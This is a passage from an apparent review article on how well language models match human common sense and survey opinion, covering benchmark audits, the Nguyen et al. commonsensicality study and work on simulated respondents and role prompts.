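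People can still hold different beliefs when a question is clear and everyone is paying attention. The CommonsenseQA item about an unexpected decent outcome may be an example. Palta and colleagues found no prominent problem with its wording, yet the raters' favourite was not the keyed answer. Whether people are more likely to thank God or to talk to each other presumably depends on how religious they are, and readers will have different people in mind. The researchers suggest that noise in the ratings could explain such cases, and with so few raters it may be the whole explanation. A clearer example, though an invented one, is a question about the usual colour of a wedding dress. If the keyed answer were white, someone who correctly described weddings in India would lose the mark.

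Carelessness and ambiguity make a score less accurate, but only real differences of belief are relevant to whose common sense a test measures. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that common-sense tests have built in one culture's assumptions and treated them as universal. This is plausible, but the audits can't show how often it happens. Palta and colleagues' raters all had a degree and lived in the United States, so the study could not have detected a difference between countries.

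Ying and colleagues found questions about irony and fantasy on which confident participants gave answers at opposite ends of the scale. This looks more like a division of opinion than carelessness, although the two sides may have understood the question differently. A researcher could check by asking the same people again, adding the missing context, and seeing whether any remaining division matches the groups people belong to. Tests written for several cultures make part of that comparison possible.

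### The case for a key

A test need not always follow the majority. Whether a trophy fits in a suitcase depends on their sizes, and anyone can check the keyed answer about the yolk with an egg. A model that reproduced a popular error could also be dangerous, for instance if most people thought it was safe to mix bleach with ammonia. Ying and colleagues accept that some tasks have a correct answer whatever people think, and that copying human errors on these may do harm, but they consider a fixed answer key misguided for matters such as moral permissibility and humour.

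Kejriwal and colleagues note that people score 90 percent or less on Social IQa, and object to calling them wrong on the rest, because the answer key consists of other people's labels. The objection is fair for the question about how Ash feels, but much weaker for the one about the trophy, where someone who picks the suitcase has probably misread the sentence. On questions like the trophy one, the choice between a key and a vote seldom matters anyway, because Whiting and Watts found that people agreed most on plain facts about the physical world. It seems sensible to keep a key for questions that something other than opinion could settle, which include most of PIQA and rather little of Social IQa.

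### What a high score predicts

Even with a perfect answer key, a test would not show whether a model can use its common sense outside the test. Gevers and Daelemans ranked 23 models on HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande (a much larger test in the Winograd format), then compared these rankings with the models' rankings on eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge. The common-sense scores were a good guide to how models performed when reasoning about people with false beliefs and when following physical changes through a story to judge whether it is plausible. They did little to predict how well models from an unfamiliar family would classify sarcasm.

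A model's rank shifted by six places on average between a common-sense test and another task. At best, an average of little more than one model was in the top three on both. Removing bad questions makes a test fairer but apparently no more useful for choosing a model, since cleaned-up tests, including GoldenSwag, predicted performance on other tasks no better than the originals. WinoGrande's correlation with the false-belief task was 0.88, while a paraphrased version's was 0.35.

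Some of the successful predictions may reflect general ability. None of the correlations was statistically reliable once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for the models' size, family and scores on tests of other subjects. With only 23 models, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect, and some tasks were small (one had just 31 items). The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

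A score of 95 percent on HellaSwag is good evidence that a model knows how ordinary activities usually go, at least as English captions and how-to articles describe them. It is much weaker evidence of how the model judges claims that people disagree about, because, as Ying and colleagues note, test designers often leave out questions on which their annotators disagree.

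## How closely do models match people's judgements of everyday claims?

Nguyen and colleagues gave 35 models all 4,407 claims from Whiting and Watts's survey, including those people disagree about. They asked the same two questions as the survey and compared the models' answers with those of the 2,046 people surveyed. Ten of the models were commercial and available only through their developers' services, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The other 25 were open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and had between 80 million and 180 billion parameters. All 35 came out between October 2022 and June 2024 except GPT-5, from August 2025, so the results provide little direct evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

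The researchers used the answers in two ways, treating each model first as one more person taking the survey and then as a whole population of imaginary respondents.

### A model as one respondent

For the first comparison, the researchers scored each model's more likely answers against the human majority, as they would score a person's. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 71.9 percent of the claims (its consensus) and correctly predicted the majority's answer on 79.6 percent (its awareness). Its overall score was √(0.719 × 0.796), or about 75.7 percent, compared with 79.4 percent for the median person.

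| Model | Released | Parameters | Consensus (%) | Awareness (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 141 billion | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| Mistral-Large | February 2024 | undisclosed | 80.4 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | undisclosed | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | 80.2 | 80.7 | 80.4 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 11 billion | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
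| GPT-5 | August 2025 | undisclosed | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | undisclosed | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | undisclosed | 72.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 66.6 | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | undisclosed | 58.8 | 64.1 | 61.4 |
| Flan-T5-Small | October 2022 | 80 million | 34.4 | 33.9 | 34.2 |

Each person rated only 50 claims, and some sets of 50 are easier than others. The researchers therefore compared each model with each person by scoring the model on only that person's 50 claims and checking which score was higher. Mixtral-8x22B, the best model, beat 64.5 percent of the people. Claude 3 Opus beat about a third of them, and 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median.

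These rankings make some fairly small gaps look large. Claude 3 Opus is four points below the median person, which is about two claims in 50, and Mixtral-8x22B is three points above. Luck also matters with so few claims. Someone who agrees with the majority 80 percent of the time in the long run will quite often score 74 or 86 percent on a particular set. This luck spreads out people's scores and pulls every model's ranking towards the middle, so a longer questionnaire would probably have put Mixtral-8x22B ahead of more people and Claude 3 Opus ahead of fewer.

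The study doesn't report what a respondent would score by agreeing with every claim, but two models' scores suggest an answer. Nguyen and colleagues also scored the models separately on twelve kinds of claim, such as facts, opinions and figures of speech. Falcon-7B's and Flan-T5-Small's scores add up to between 100 and 101 percent on each of the twelve kinds and on the whole collection. This would happen if Falcon-7B said yes to almost everything and Flan-T5-Small said no to almost everything. If so, the majority accepted about two-thirds of the claims, and a respondent who agreed with all of them would score about 66 percent.

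By that standard, the median person's 79 percent is less impressive than it sounds, and some of the models did badly. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet both scored about 61 percent, less than they would have scored by agreeing with every claim. They probably didn't lack the knowledge. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test built from elementary science facts, such as that magnets attract certain metals, Claude 3 Sonnet got 91.8 percent right, and people get 91.7 percent. More likely, the two models rejected too many claims that people accepted.

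Across the 22 models with OpenBookQA results, the researchers found no significant relationship between accuracy on that test and commonsensicality. They also found no significant relationship between commonsensicality and ratings on LMArena, a website where users put a question to two models at once and choose the better reply. GPT-5 had the highest rating of the 24 models with LMArena ratings, yet it scored about a point lower on commonsensicality than GPT-3.5. The correlation across the 24 models was 0.22, with a margin of error from −0.21 to 0.57, so the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship.

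### Why some small models did well

Within a model family, larger models generally scored higher. The researchers fitted a regression to 23 models from six families, giving each family its own starting level, and estimated that a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an average gain of 8.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 13.4). Yet Mistral-7B, which can run on a good home computer, scored almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo and higher than GPT-5.

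The two findings are compatible because the regression compares models within the same family. These models usually share much of their training data and post-training, so size is one of the main differences between them. Models from different families also differ in training data and post-training. Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B have about the same number of parameters, but their scores are 14 points apart, a larger difference than the average gain from a tenfold increase in size.

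Scores also seem to level off as models get larger. Alibaba's Qwen2 family rose from 66.8 percent at half a billion parameters to 80.4 percent at 7 billion, but a further tenfold increase, to 72 billion, added less than a percentage point. Some ceiling is expected, because when a claim divides people almost evenly, chance largely decides which side has a majority among 23 raters, and more knowledge won't help a model predict the result.

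Meta's LLaMA-2 family doesn't fit the pattern. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.0 percent, the 13-billion one 46.5 and the 70-billion one 63.5. The researchers suspect that Meta trained the three differently, but they have no direct evidence.

### A model as a whole population

Researchers have also used language models to stand in for many people at once. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) traces the idea to Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 short descriptions of people's backgrounds and found that it could reproduce the spread of opinion in a large American election survey. Nguyen and colleagues gave all their simulated respondents the same prompt, with no background descriptions.

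The researchers treated a model that answers yes to a claim with a probability of 0.70 as a population in which 70 percent agree, and scored each claim within that population as they would among people. "Experience is imperative to run a country" scored 60 percent among GPT-3.5's simulated respondents, compared with 83 percent among people, because most of the simulated respondents did not expect others to agree with it, although nearly all of them agreed themselves.

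If a model reproduced human common sense well, claims that scored high among people would also score high in its population. The researchers tested this by correlating the two sets of scores across all 4,407 claims, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.60, so a model cannot be expected to reach 1. The best models, Falcon-180B, Flan-T5-XXL and Mixtral-8x7B, had correlations between 0.41 and 0.43. Five models had no significant correlation with people, and LLaMA-3-8B had a slightly negative one.

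Larger Falcon models did better, with scores rising from 0.19 to 0.37 to 0.43. OpenAI's scores fell from 0.33 for GPT-3.5 to 0.24 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.13 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo was better than the median person when treated as a single respondent, but mediocre when treated as a population. This can happen because a single respondent gives the same answer whether the model's probability is 0.55 or 0.99, while in a population 0.55 means people are split and 0.99 means they nearly all agree. Many models gave near-unanimous answers on almost everything, probably because of their post-training, whereas people's answers were spread much more widely.

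The correlation does not reflect how high the scores are overall. Falcon-40B had one of the better correlations, at 0.37, but its claims' scores differed from the human scores by 53 points on average, compared with 21 points for Flan-T5-XXL. The correlation also does not reflect which side a population takes. If everyone in one population says a ball is round, everyone in another says it is not, and each population knows its own majority view, the claim scores 100 percent in both. The correlation therefore shows whether the same claims are settled among people and among simulated respondents, but not whether the two groups give the same answers. The single-respondent scores are a better guide to that.

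Combined, the models predicted human scores much better than any of them did alone. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts a claim's human score from its scores in all 35 simulated populations. To avoid testing the regression on the claims used to fit it, they divided the claims into 50 groups and predicted each group using the other 49. The combined prediction explained 36 percent of the variation in the human scores (an R² of 0.36), compared with 17 percent for the best single models, 3 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 1 percent for GPT-4o.

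An R² of 0.36 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.60, the same as between the two halves of the human sample. But the comparison favours the models, because the regression used people's scores on thousands of other claims to set each model's weight. Combining the models helps because they make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel out. This result doesn't show that a panel of models could replace a survey in a community where nobody has collected ratings, because setting the weights required human ratings.

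### The claims that separate models from people

The researchers sorted the claims in six ways: fact or opinion, physical or social, literal or figurative, positive or normative, knowledge or reasoning, and everyday or abstract. People agreed more on the first kind in each pair. Flan-T5-XXL's simulated population showed nearly the same pattern on all six pairs. The populations simulated by Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0 and GPT-4o matched people on four.

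Gemini Pro 1.0 differed most clearly. Its simulated respondents rated figures of speech such as "The clash of ideas brings forth the spark of truth" 3.7 points more commonsensical than literal claims, and abstract claims 5.2 points more commonsensical than everyday ones. The researchers wonder whether Google's training data contained unusually many aphorisms, but could not check.

Aphorisms also make up 15 of the 25 claims on which the most models gave different answers about their own opinion and other people's. The first on the list is "Life is not separate from death it only seems that way", on which 19 of the 35 models gave different answers. But the list also includes the claim that when a person leaves a fast-food restaurant with a bag, the bag will be full of food.

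When treated as single respondents, nearly all the models scored higher on facts than on opinions, as one would expect. But GPT-5 scored only 77.8 percent on facts, while Falcon-180B, a much less capable model from 2023, scored 85.4 percent. GPT-5 and GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on everyday claims than on abstract ones, although people agree more about everyday claims. These two models surely contain more information about everyday life than Falcon-180B does, so something other than missing information must be lowering their scores.

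GPT-4o's explanations suggest one possible reason for the gap. It sometimes rejected the claim "People open a window when they feel hot" because some people would turn on a fan or the air conditioning instead. It also sometimes rejected the claim that people starting a new job do what is expected of them, because not everybody does. Most people presumably take such sentences to describe what people usually do, and would find these objections pedantic. A model that interprets them as "everyone, always" will reject many claims that it would accept as generally true. The handful of published explanations can't show how much of the gap comes from this interpretation.

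### When the majority is wrong

A knowledgeable model may also disagree with people because people are mistaken. Consider an invented set of 100 claims, all of which most people accept. Ninety are true, and ten are popular errors, such as that humans use only ten percent of their brains. A model accepts the ninety truths and rejects the ten errors, but correctly predicts what the majority thinks about all 100. Its score is:

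consensus = 90 / 100 = 90 percent

awareness = 100 / 100 = 100 percent

commonsensicality = √(0.90 × 1.00) = 94.9 percent

A second model that matched the majority on every claim, including the ten errors, would score 100 percent. A third model that believed the ten errors and rejected ten of the true claims would score 94.9 percent, the same as the first, even though it is wrong about twenty claims and the first is wrong about none. The score measures how often a model agrees with the majority of raters, even when the majority is wrong.

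The two parts of the score are therefore more informative than the total. GPT-5 ranks 25th of the 35 models for consensus, which is based on its own opinions, but 11th for awareness, which is based on its knowledge of other people's. Its awareness score is nearly eight points higher. When GPT-5 disagreed with people, it may have been rejecting popular errors, reading sentences too strictly, or declining to endorse political slogans. Nguyen and colleagues didn't sort its disagreements by cause, and the overall score of 75.7 percent can't be used to tell them apart. The awareness score of 79.6 percent is more relevant for someone who wants an assistant that understands what other people take for granted.

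### How much depends on the wording

The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o the questions again after adding an instruction. It told the model that it was an independent participant in an academic survey about common sense, and that it should ignore what the researchers might want to hear. The results changed a good deal:

| Model | Overall score, original prompt (%) | Overall score, with instruction (%) | Correlation, original prompt | Correlation, with instruction |
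|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.8 | 63.7 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.6 | 82.1 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 81.3 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The instruction raised GPT-4o from four points below the median person to two points above, level with Mistral-Large. GPT-3.5 lost 13 points and fell below the score it would have got by agreeing with everything. If the researchers had used this prompt throughout, the number of models below the human median and the order of the models might well have been different. The finding that 25 of 35 models fell short comes from one reasonable wording of the prompt, which the researchers had registered before they collected the answers.

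Taking the first word of a reply as the model's opinion can also mislead. In one reply to "One must discard the prejudice that the truth must be something tangible", GPT-4o began with "No" and then explained that it tended to agree. When the researchers asked it to explain first and answer at the end, it never said no to this claim in 100 attempts. GPT-5 normally reasons before it replies, and this can't be switched off, so the researchers told it to give no explanation or reasoning, though most people who use such a model let it think first.

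### How fair the comparison with people is

People had a small advantage, because their own votes counted towards the majority and the models' did not. To check whether this mattered, the researchers added each model's vote to the human ones and recalculated its score. An extra vote can only change the majority when people are almost evenly split. For instance, adding Claude 3 Opus's "no" to the saying about showing up would leave 12 of 22 votes in favour, still a majority.

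Every model gained between one and two points, and their order hardly changed. Mixtral-8x22B rose from 82.3 to 83.6 percent and GPT-5 from 75.7 to 77.0. Judging by these overall scores, one more model, a slightly earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo, would have scored slightly above the median person. The head start is real, but it is too small to explain why most of the models fell short.

The choice of raters is a more serious limitation, since a model that disagrees with American online workers might agree with another group. GPT-4o ranked below two-thirds of these participants, but Nguyen and colleagues say it is unclear where it would rank among American college students. Nobody has tested the models on the same claims against raters in Nigeria or Japan, or in other languages.

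Some paid respondents also don't try to answer truthfully. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) calls them one of the most urgent problems in polls that anyone can choose to join. Pew tested three ways to screen them out, and one of these, matching respondents to voter records, made the results less accurate because it also removed genuine people. Whiting and Watts relied partly on participants saying they had answered honestly, which dishonest participants can say too. There is no sign that bogus answers were common in their sample. Any that remained would have added random votes, making people look more divided than they are and the majority harder for a model to match.

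### What newer models might score

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with models released in 2026, and CSSLab's project page lists no such rerun. Extrapolating to those models would be risky because, although the Falcon and Qwen2 results suggest that more capable models do better, OpenAI's newer models did no better than its older ones. The closest thing to an update, from 2025, shows that the task matters at least as much as the model.

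In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate the average American rating of 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. The scenarios combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers measured how far each model and each person was from the actual average. GPT-4.5 came closer than every person surveyed. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7 percent of them, GPT-5 than 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0 percent.

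GPT-5 beat almost everyone in the study of norms but fell below the median in the other study, so the model's age can't explain the difference. The two studies used different questions. In the study of norms, the models estimated the average rating, whereas people gave their own ratings. Suppose half of the respondents rate eating on a bus 2 and the other half rate it 8. The average is 5, so each respondent is 3 points away, while a model that answers 5 is exactly right. The model would beat everyone even if they all knew that opinion was divided.

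Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison. They argue that when people rate how appropriate a behaviour is, they mostly report what they believe the shared norm to be, so their ratings are already estimates of the consensus. This is plausible for shouting in church, where few people would offer a purely personal view, but less convincing for behaviour that people disagree about, which is where averaging helps the model most. A fairer comparison would ask people to estimate the average too.

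Even so, the models were clearly good at predicting people's ratings. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89 percent of the variation in the average ratings, which no quirk in the comparison with individuals could produce. Its largest errors were odd. It rated reading in church 2.7, while people's average was 6.4, perhaps because its estimate did not account for prayer books. It also rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while people rated it 7.7. Models from different companies tended to make errors on the same scenarios, so asking several of them would not have removed these mistakes.

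Estimating people's average answer well doesn't make a model good at simulating individual people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) used two surveys to test whether models' simulated respondents resembled real ones across all their answers, not just question by question. None of the models covered the range of real respondents as well as a human sample did. In the main tests, they all did worse than a simple method that drew the answer to each question independently. Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) also found that simulated respondents estimated American public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. These studies concern survey opinions rather than everyday claims, but they give little reason to think that newer models can simulate a population well.

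## Can models reproduce disagreement as well as majority opinion?

A model may correctly predict the majority opinion and still be badly wrong about how many people disagree. The example below uses a question from a Pew Research Center survey, "How would you describe your household's financial situation?", with four assumed answers and invented percentages.

| | Comfortable | A little left over | Just getting by | Not enough |
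|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 52 | 20 | 8 |
| Model A | 3 | 94 | 3 | 0 |
| Model B | 25 | 33 | 34 | 8 |

Model A gets the majority answer right, and model B narrowly gets it wrong. To compare the whole spread of answers, researchers often use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

model A: ½ × (0.17 + 0.42 + 0.17 + 0.08) = 0.42

model B: ½ × (0.05 + 0.19 + 0.14 + 0) = 0.19

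The distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) and equals the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match people's. Assigning 25 percent to each answer, with no knowledge of what people think, would give a distance of 0.27. Model A's distance is greater than that, although it would have done well as a single respondent in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

### Early hopes for simulated samples

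Much of the interest in simulated respondents goes back to *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They argued that a language model contains many patterns of opinion, and that a suitable prompt can select a particular group's pattern. For each of thousands of real participants in American surveys, they wrote a short first-person text giving the person's ideology, party, race, gender, income and age, and had GPT-3, a base model from 2020, continue it.

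In one study, researchers asked GPT-3 for four words that describe supporters of one of the main parties. When simulating a strong Republican, GPT-3 described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. The researchers then showed lists by people and by GPT-3 to 2,873 judges, who thought that 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's came from a human.

The method was also meant to correct for the skewed mix of people who write on the internet. If the model can predict how each kind of person tends to vote, researchers can take the number of people of each kind from a representative survey. Argyle and colleagues concluded that, in American politics, researchers could "confidently use" simulated samples to explore hypotheses before paying for human participants. They did not claim that GPT-3 could simulate a specific individual.

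This was a reasonable hope, but the judges' test was easy to pass. A list can pass for human even if the model produces such lists more or less often than people do. Party politics is also a favourable subject, because a person's party predicts many of their other opinions. Later studies reached different conclusions about whether simulated samples worked, and many of them used post-trained assistants instead of base models. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, argue that much of the conflict comes from treating two different tasks as one.

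### Answering as people and predicting their answers

A researcher can have a model answer many times as an individual and pool the answers (emulation), or ask it what share of a population would give each answer (estimation). The invented models above could have produced their percentages by either method.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that models describe a spread of opinion better than they reproduce it. In a test with a biased coin, the prompt gave the probability of heads, but the probability that models put on answering "H" was often far from it. The results were much closer to the given probability when the researchers asked models to state it in words or to write a string of 30 flips.

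The result was the same for questions about politics, values and books. GPT-4's average distance from people's answers was 0.55 when the researchers read off its token probabilities, as Nguyen and colleagues did for many of their models. The distance was 0.23 when GPT-4 stated percentages, and an even split was 0.36 away. On the two sets of questions that people also tried, GPT-4's stated percentages were 0.20 away, and people's guesses about the groups' answers were 0.25 away. Meister and colleagues do not find this very encouraging, because people are known to misjudge what the other party thinks, and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses.

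Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the two tasks in three base models and their post-trained versions. They used 59 questions about economic matters from a Pew survey of September 2019, each with four possible answers. They asked every question seven times, once for Americans in general and once each for Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with upper incomes.

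For emulation, the researchers collected 100 free-text answers to each question without showing the model the four options. They had a base model continue an interview in which the participant might already have said "I am a Democrat", and instructed a post-trained model to answer as a person with that attribute. Another language model then matched each answer to one of the options. Its matches agreed with those of a member of the research team on 74 percent of a sample of 200, so the matching adds some error.

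The table gives the average total variation distance from people's answers. An even split scores 0.271.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | – | 0.142 |

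The base model was a better emulator than its post-trained counterpart in all 21 comparisons (three pairs of models under seven conditions). The post-trained model was the better estimator in two of the three pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 made the best estimates for every group.

However, the base models beat an even split in only 11 of the 21 comparisons. They beat it in 20 when the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many places along the scale an answer has to move. So when base models put answers in the wrong place, it was usually close to the right one. Some of the remaining error is chance, because only about 80 of each 100 answers were usable, and even the answers of 80 real people picked at random would typically differ from the full survey by about 0.07.

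Estimation is the better choice for someone who only wants the percentages. The post-trained version of the larger Olmo gave estimates closer to the survey than any model's emulation, and even the base version estimated better than it emulated. The advantage of base models matters when a project needs individual answers, for instance to try out interview questions. It is unknown whether the base versions of the leading models would emulate much better, because companies don't release them.

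Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured how far apart the six groups' answers were. The base models shrank these differences to about 70 percent of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The base models also more accurately reproduced which groups were close and which were far apart, with rank correlations with the human pattern of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

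Exaggerating the differences between groups and understating the variety within them may be the same fault. Suppose 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another support a tax, a gap of 10 percentage points. A model that always gives each group's majority answer will show the first group unanimously for the tax and the second unanimously against it, a gap of 100 points.

The study covers one subject in one country. Its survey dates from 2019, while some of the models' training text dates from 2024 and 2025, and opinions may have changed in between. Any such change would affect both versions of a model, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

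### Why post-training might narrow the answers

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the assistant character is responsible. They draw on the persona selection model, a theory published by Anthropic researchers in 2026, which holds that post-training narrows a base model's many possible characters to one, a helpful assistant. On this account, asking the assistant to answer as a Republican produces the assistant's impression of a Republican, and every simulated Republican comes from that one impression. The same character is useful for estimation because the share of Republicans who hold a view is a factual question, which a helpful assistant tries to answer well.

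A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve a character, is that post-training may just make likely answers more likely, turning a split of 60 to 40 into one of 95 to 5. The researchers acknowledge that their results fit both explanations. Telling them apart would require finding the stage of training at which the variety in answers disappears, and checking whether a model's answers for different groups depend on the same internal representations.

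Evidence is mixed on whether raising the temperature restores much of the lost variety, as it should if that loss were the only problem. When Meister and colleagues adjusted the temperature, GPT-4's distance fell from 0.55 to 0.27, but Llama 3 70B's fell only from 0.50 to 0.47. Grief-Albert and colleagues set the temperature of their post-trained models to 1.5, and the overlap in two-word phrases between answers was still 8 to 14 times as high as for the base models.

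In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found the effect in a much wider range of material, testing 45 models on 20 datasets, from moral dilemmas to economic choices. Post-training improved predictions on questions where people largely agreed and worsened them where people were divided. The researchers traced this to two opposing influences: post-training improves predictions by making models better at following instructions, but worsens them by making answers less varied. The comparison is imperfect because the post-trained models stated percentages, while the researchers read the base models' token probabilities.

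Their score is, in simplified form:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / even split's distance)

Model B from the first example would score about 30, and model A about −56. The best of the 45 models in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero.

The predictions of more capable models still vary less than people's responses. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had models predict how individual people played economic games and answered a personality questionnaire, then pooled the predictions. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) of Claude Opus 5's predictions was 53 percent of the human figure, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Centaur, an older model trained further on psychology experiments, reached 93 percent. But Claude Opus 5 matched the human averages more closely than Centaur did, and it ranked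 first of 20 models at predicting individuals, while Centaur ranked eighteenth.

Part of this narrowing comes from guessing well. If all you know about someone is their age, your best guess at how outgoing they are is the average for that age, so a set of such guesses will vary less than real people do. Guessing this way suits forecasting, but the guesses cannot show how much a population varies.

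### Do role prompts help?

Argyle and colleagues used role prompts to make one model answer as many different people. With post-trained models, such prompts often produce a stereotype. Meister and colleagues asked people how likely they were to read each of 235 well-known books, then asked models to answer as Democrats would. On average, real Democrats answered "very unlikely" 33 percent of the time, and simulated Democrats 13 percent. For "very likely", the figures were 12 and 25 percent. The gap shrank considerably when the prompt also included the group's real answers to five similar questions.

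In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested the effect of adding demographic profiles to prompts that asked 23 open models to rate how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were. They compared the spread of each model's ratings with that of real raters from the group named in the prompt. Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, and on average it helped with every group. It helped five of the 12 post-trained models, made no difference to two and hurt five.

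That near-zero average for post-trained models combined opposite effects. Profiles moved the models' ratings closer to those of white raters and men, and further from those of Black raters, Asian raters and women. The loss of accuracy was mostly in judgements of offensiveness. There, Black raters' scores were 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but telling a model to answer as a Black person raised its ratings by 0.080. Women's scores were almost exactly average, yet the corresponding profile raised the ratings by 0.039. Asian raters rated emails slightly less polite than others did, but the Asian profile made the models rate emails more polite. The models seem to have applied assumed differences between groups whether or not those differences existed. Each text had only about six ratings in total, so the figures for a group are reliable only as averages over many texts.

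Asking a model to predict how a person from a given country would answer generally brings it closer to that country's real answers than telling it to answer as that person. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models. They told the model that the user came from a certain country, told it to answer as a person from there, or asked it how such a person would answer. For GPT-5.4, these prompts reduced the distance from the country's real answers by 0.007, 0.031 and 0.073 respectively, from about 0.34. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, while the three prompts worked about equally well for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the researchers collected only one answer per question and prompt, the study shows whether a model's typical answer moves towards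 a country's but provides little evidence about whether the model can reproduce disagreement within that country.

Country and age group only roughly predict what someone believes, so Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, described people by their values instead. They turned real respondents' answers to a few World Values Survey questions, on matters such as religion and authority, into short descriptions. Models then answered other questions from the survey as each of these people. Across ten countries, this usually predicted the average answer better than naming the country or listing demographic traits. The gains were largest in countries such as Ghana, where the models' predictions were otherwise poor.

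The answers still varied much less than people's. Raising the temperature spreads them out, but it also drags the average towards the middle of the scale. If most of the probability is on "strongly agree", it can only spread in one direction. Abels and colleagues therefore added a correction:

new probability of answer k ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β × rₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's original probability for answer k, rₖ is that answer's position on the scale, and T is the temperature. β is set so that the average stays the same. When T was set from people's answers to other questions, the spread of the model's answers came much closer to the human spread. But the method needs a survey of the population's values first, and further survey answers to set the temperature.

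Models may also contain knowledge about groups that a role prompt doesn't bring out. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examined the internal activity of Mistral-7B, a small open model, as it processed descriptions of 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. In some parts of the network, groups with similar real survey answers also had similar representations, with correlations of up to about 0.6, though the match was weak for combinations of race and religion. Yet replacing one group with another in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2 percent of their average error.

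### Beliefs that go together and beliefs that change

Even a model that got every percentage right could combine the answers in ways that people do not. Half of a population may support one policy and half may support another, but these percentages don't show whether the same people support both. The previous section described simulated respondents that failed a test of this kind. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem at the level of groups. It took ten groups, such as Germans, conservatives and women, and identified which World Values Survey answers tended to rise and fall together from one group to the next.

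Two random halves of the human data produced almost identical patterns, with a correlation of 0.999. Phi-3 Mini, when given role prompts, produced a pattern that correlated with the human one at only 0.16. A version trained further on Reddit posts from each group came closer to people's answers on individual questions, but its pattern had an even lower correlation with the human one, at 0.09. Phi-3 Mini is very small by current standards, so a leading model might do much better. Even so, these results show that judging a simulated population one question at a time can be misleading.

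A survey also records beliefs at a single moment, whereas many experiments test what changes them. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) repeated one experiment with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing the original participants using profiles based on their survey answers. Participants rated their confidence in a religious or scientific belief from 1 to 7, then learned that a trusted expert who shared the belief had said either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery" about how it works.

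| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting confidence, religion | 5.39 | 5.08 to 5.49 |
| Starting confidence, science | 5.93 | 5.27 to 6.02 |
| Change after "mystery", religion | −0.61 | −0.25 to +0.09 |
| Change after "mystery", science | −1.13 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

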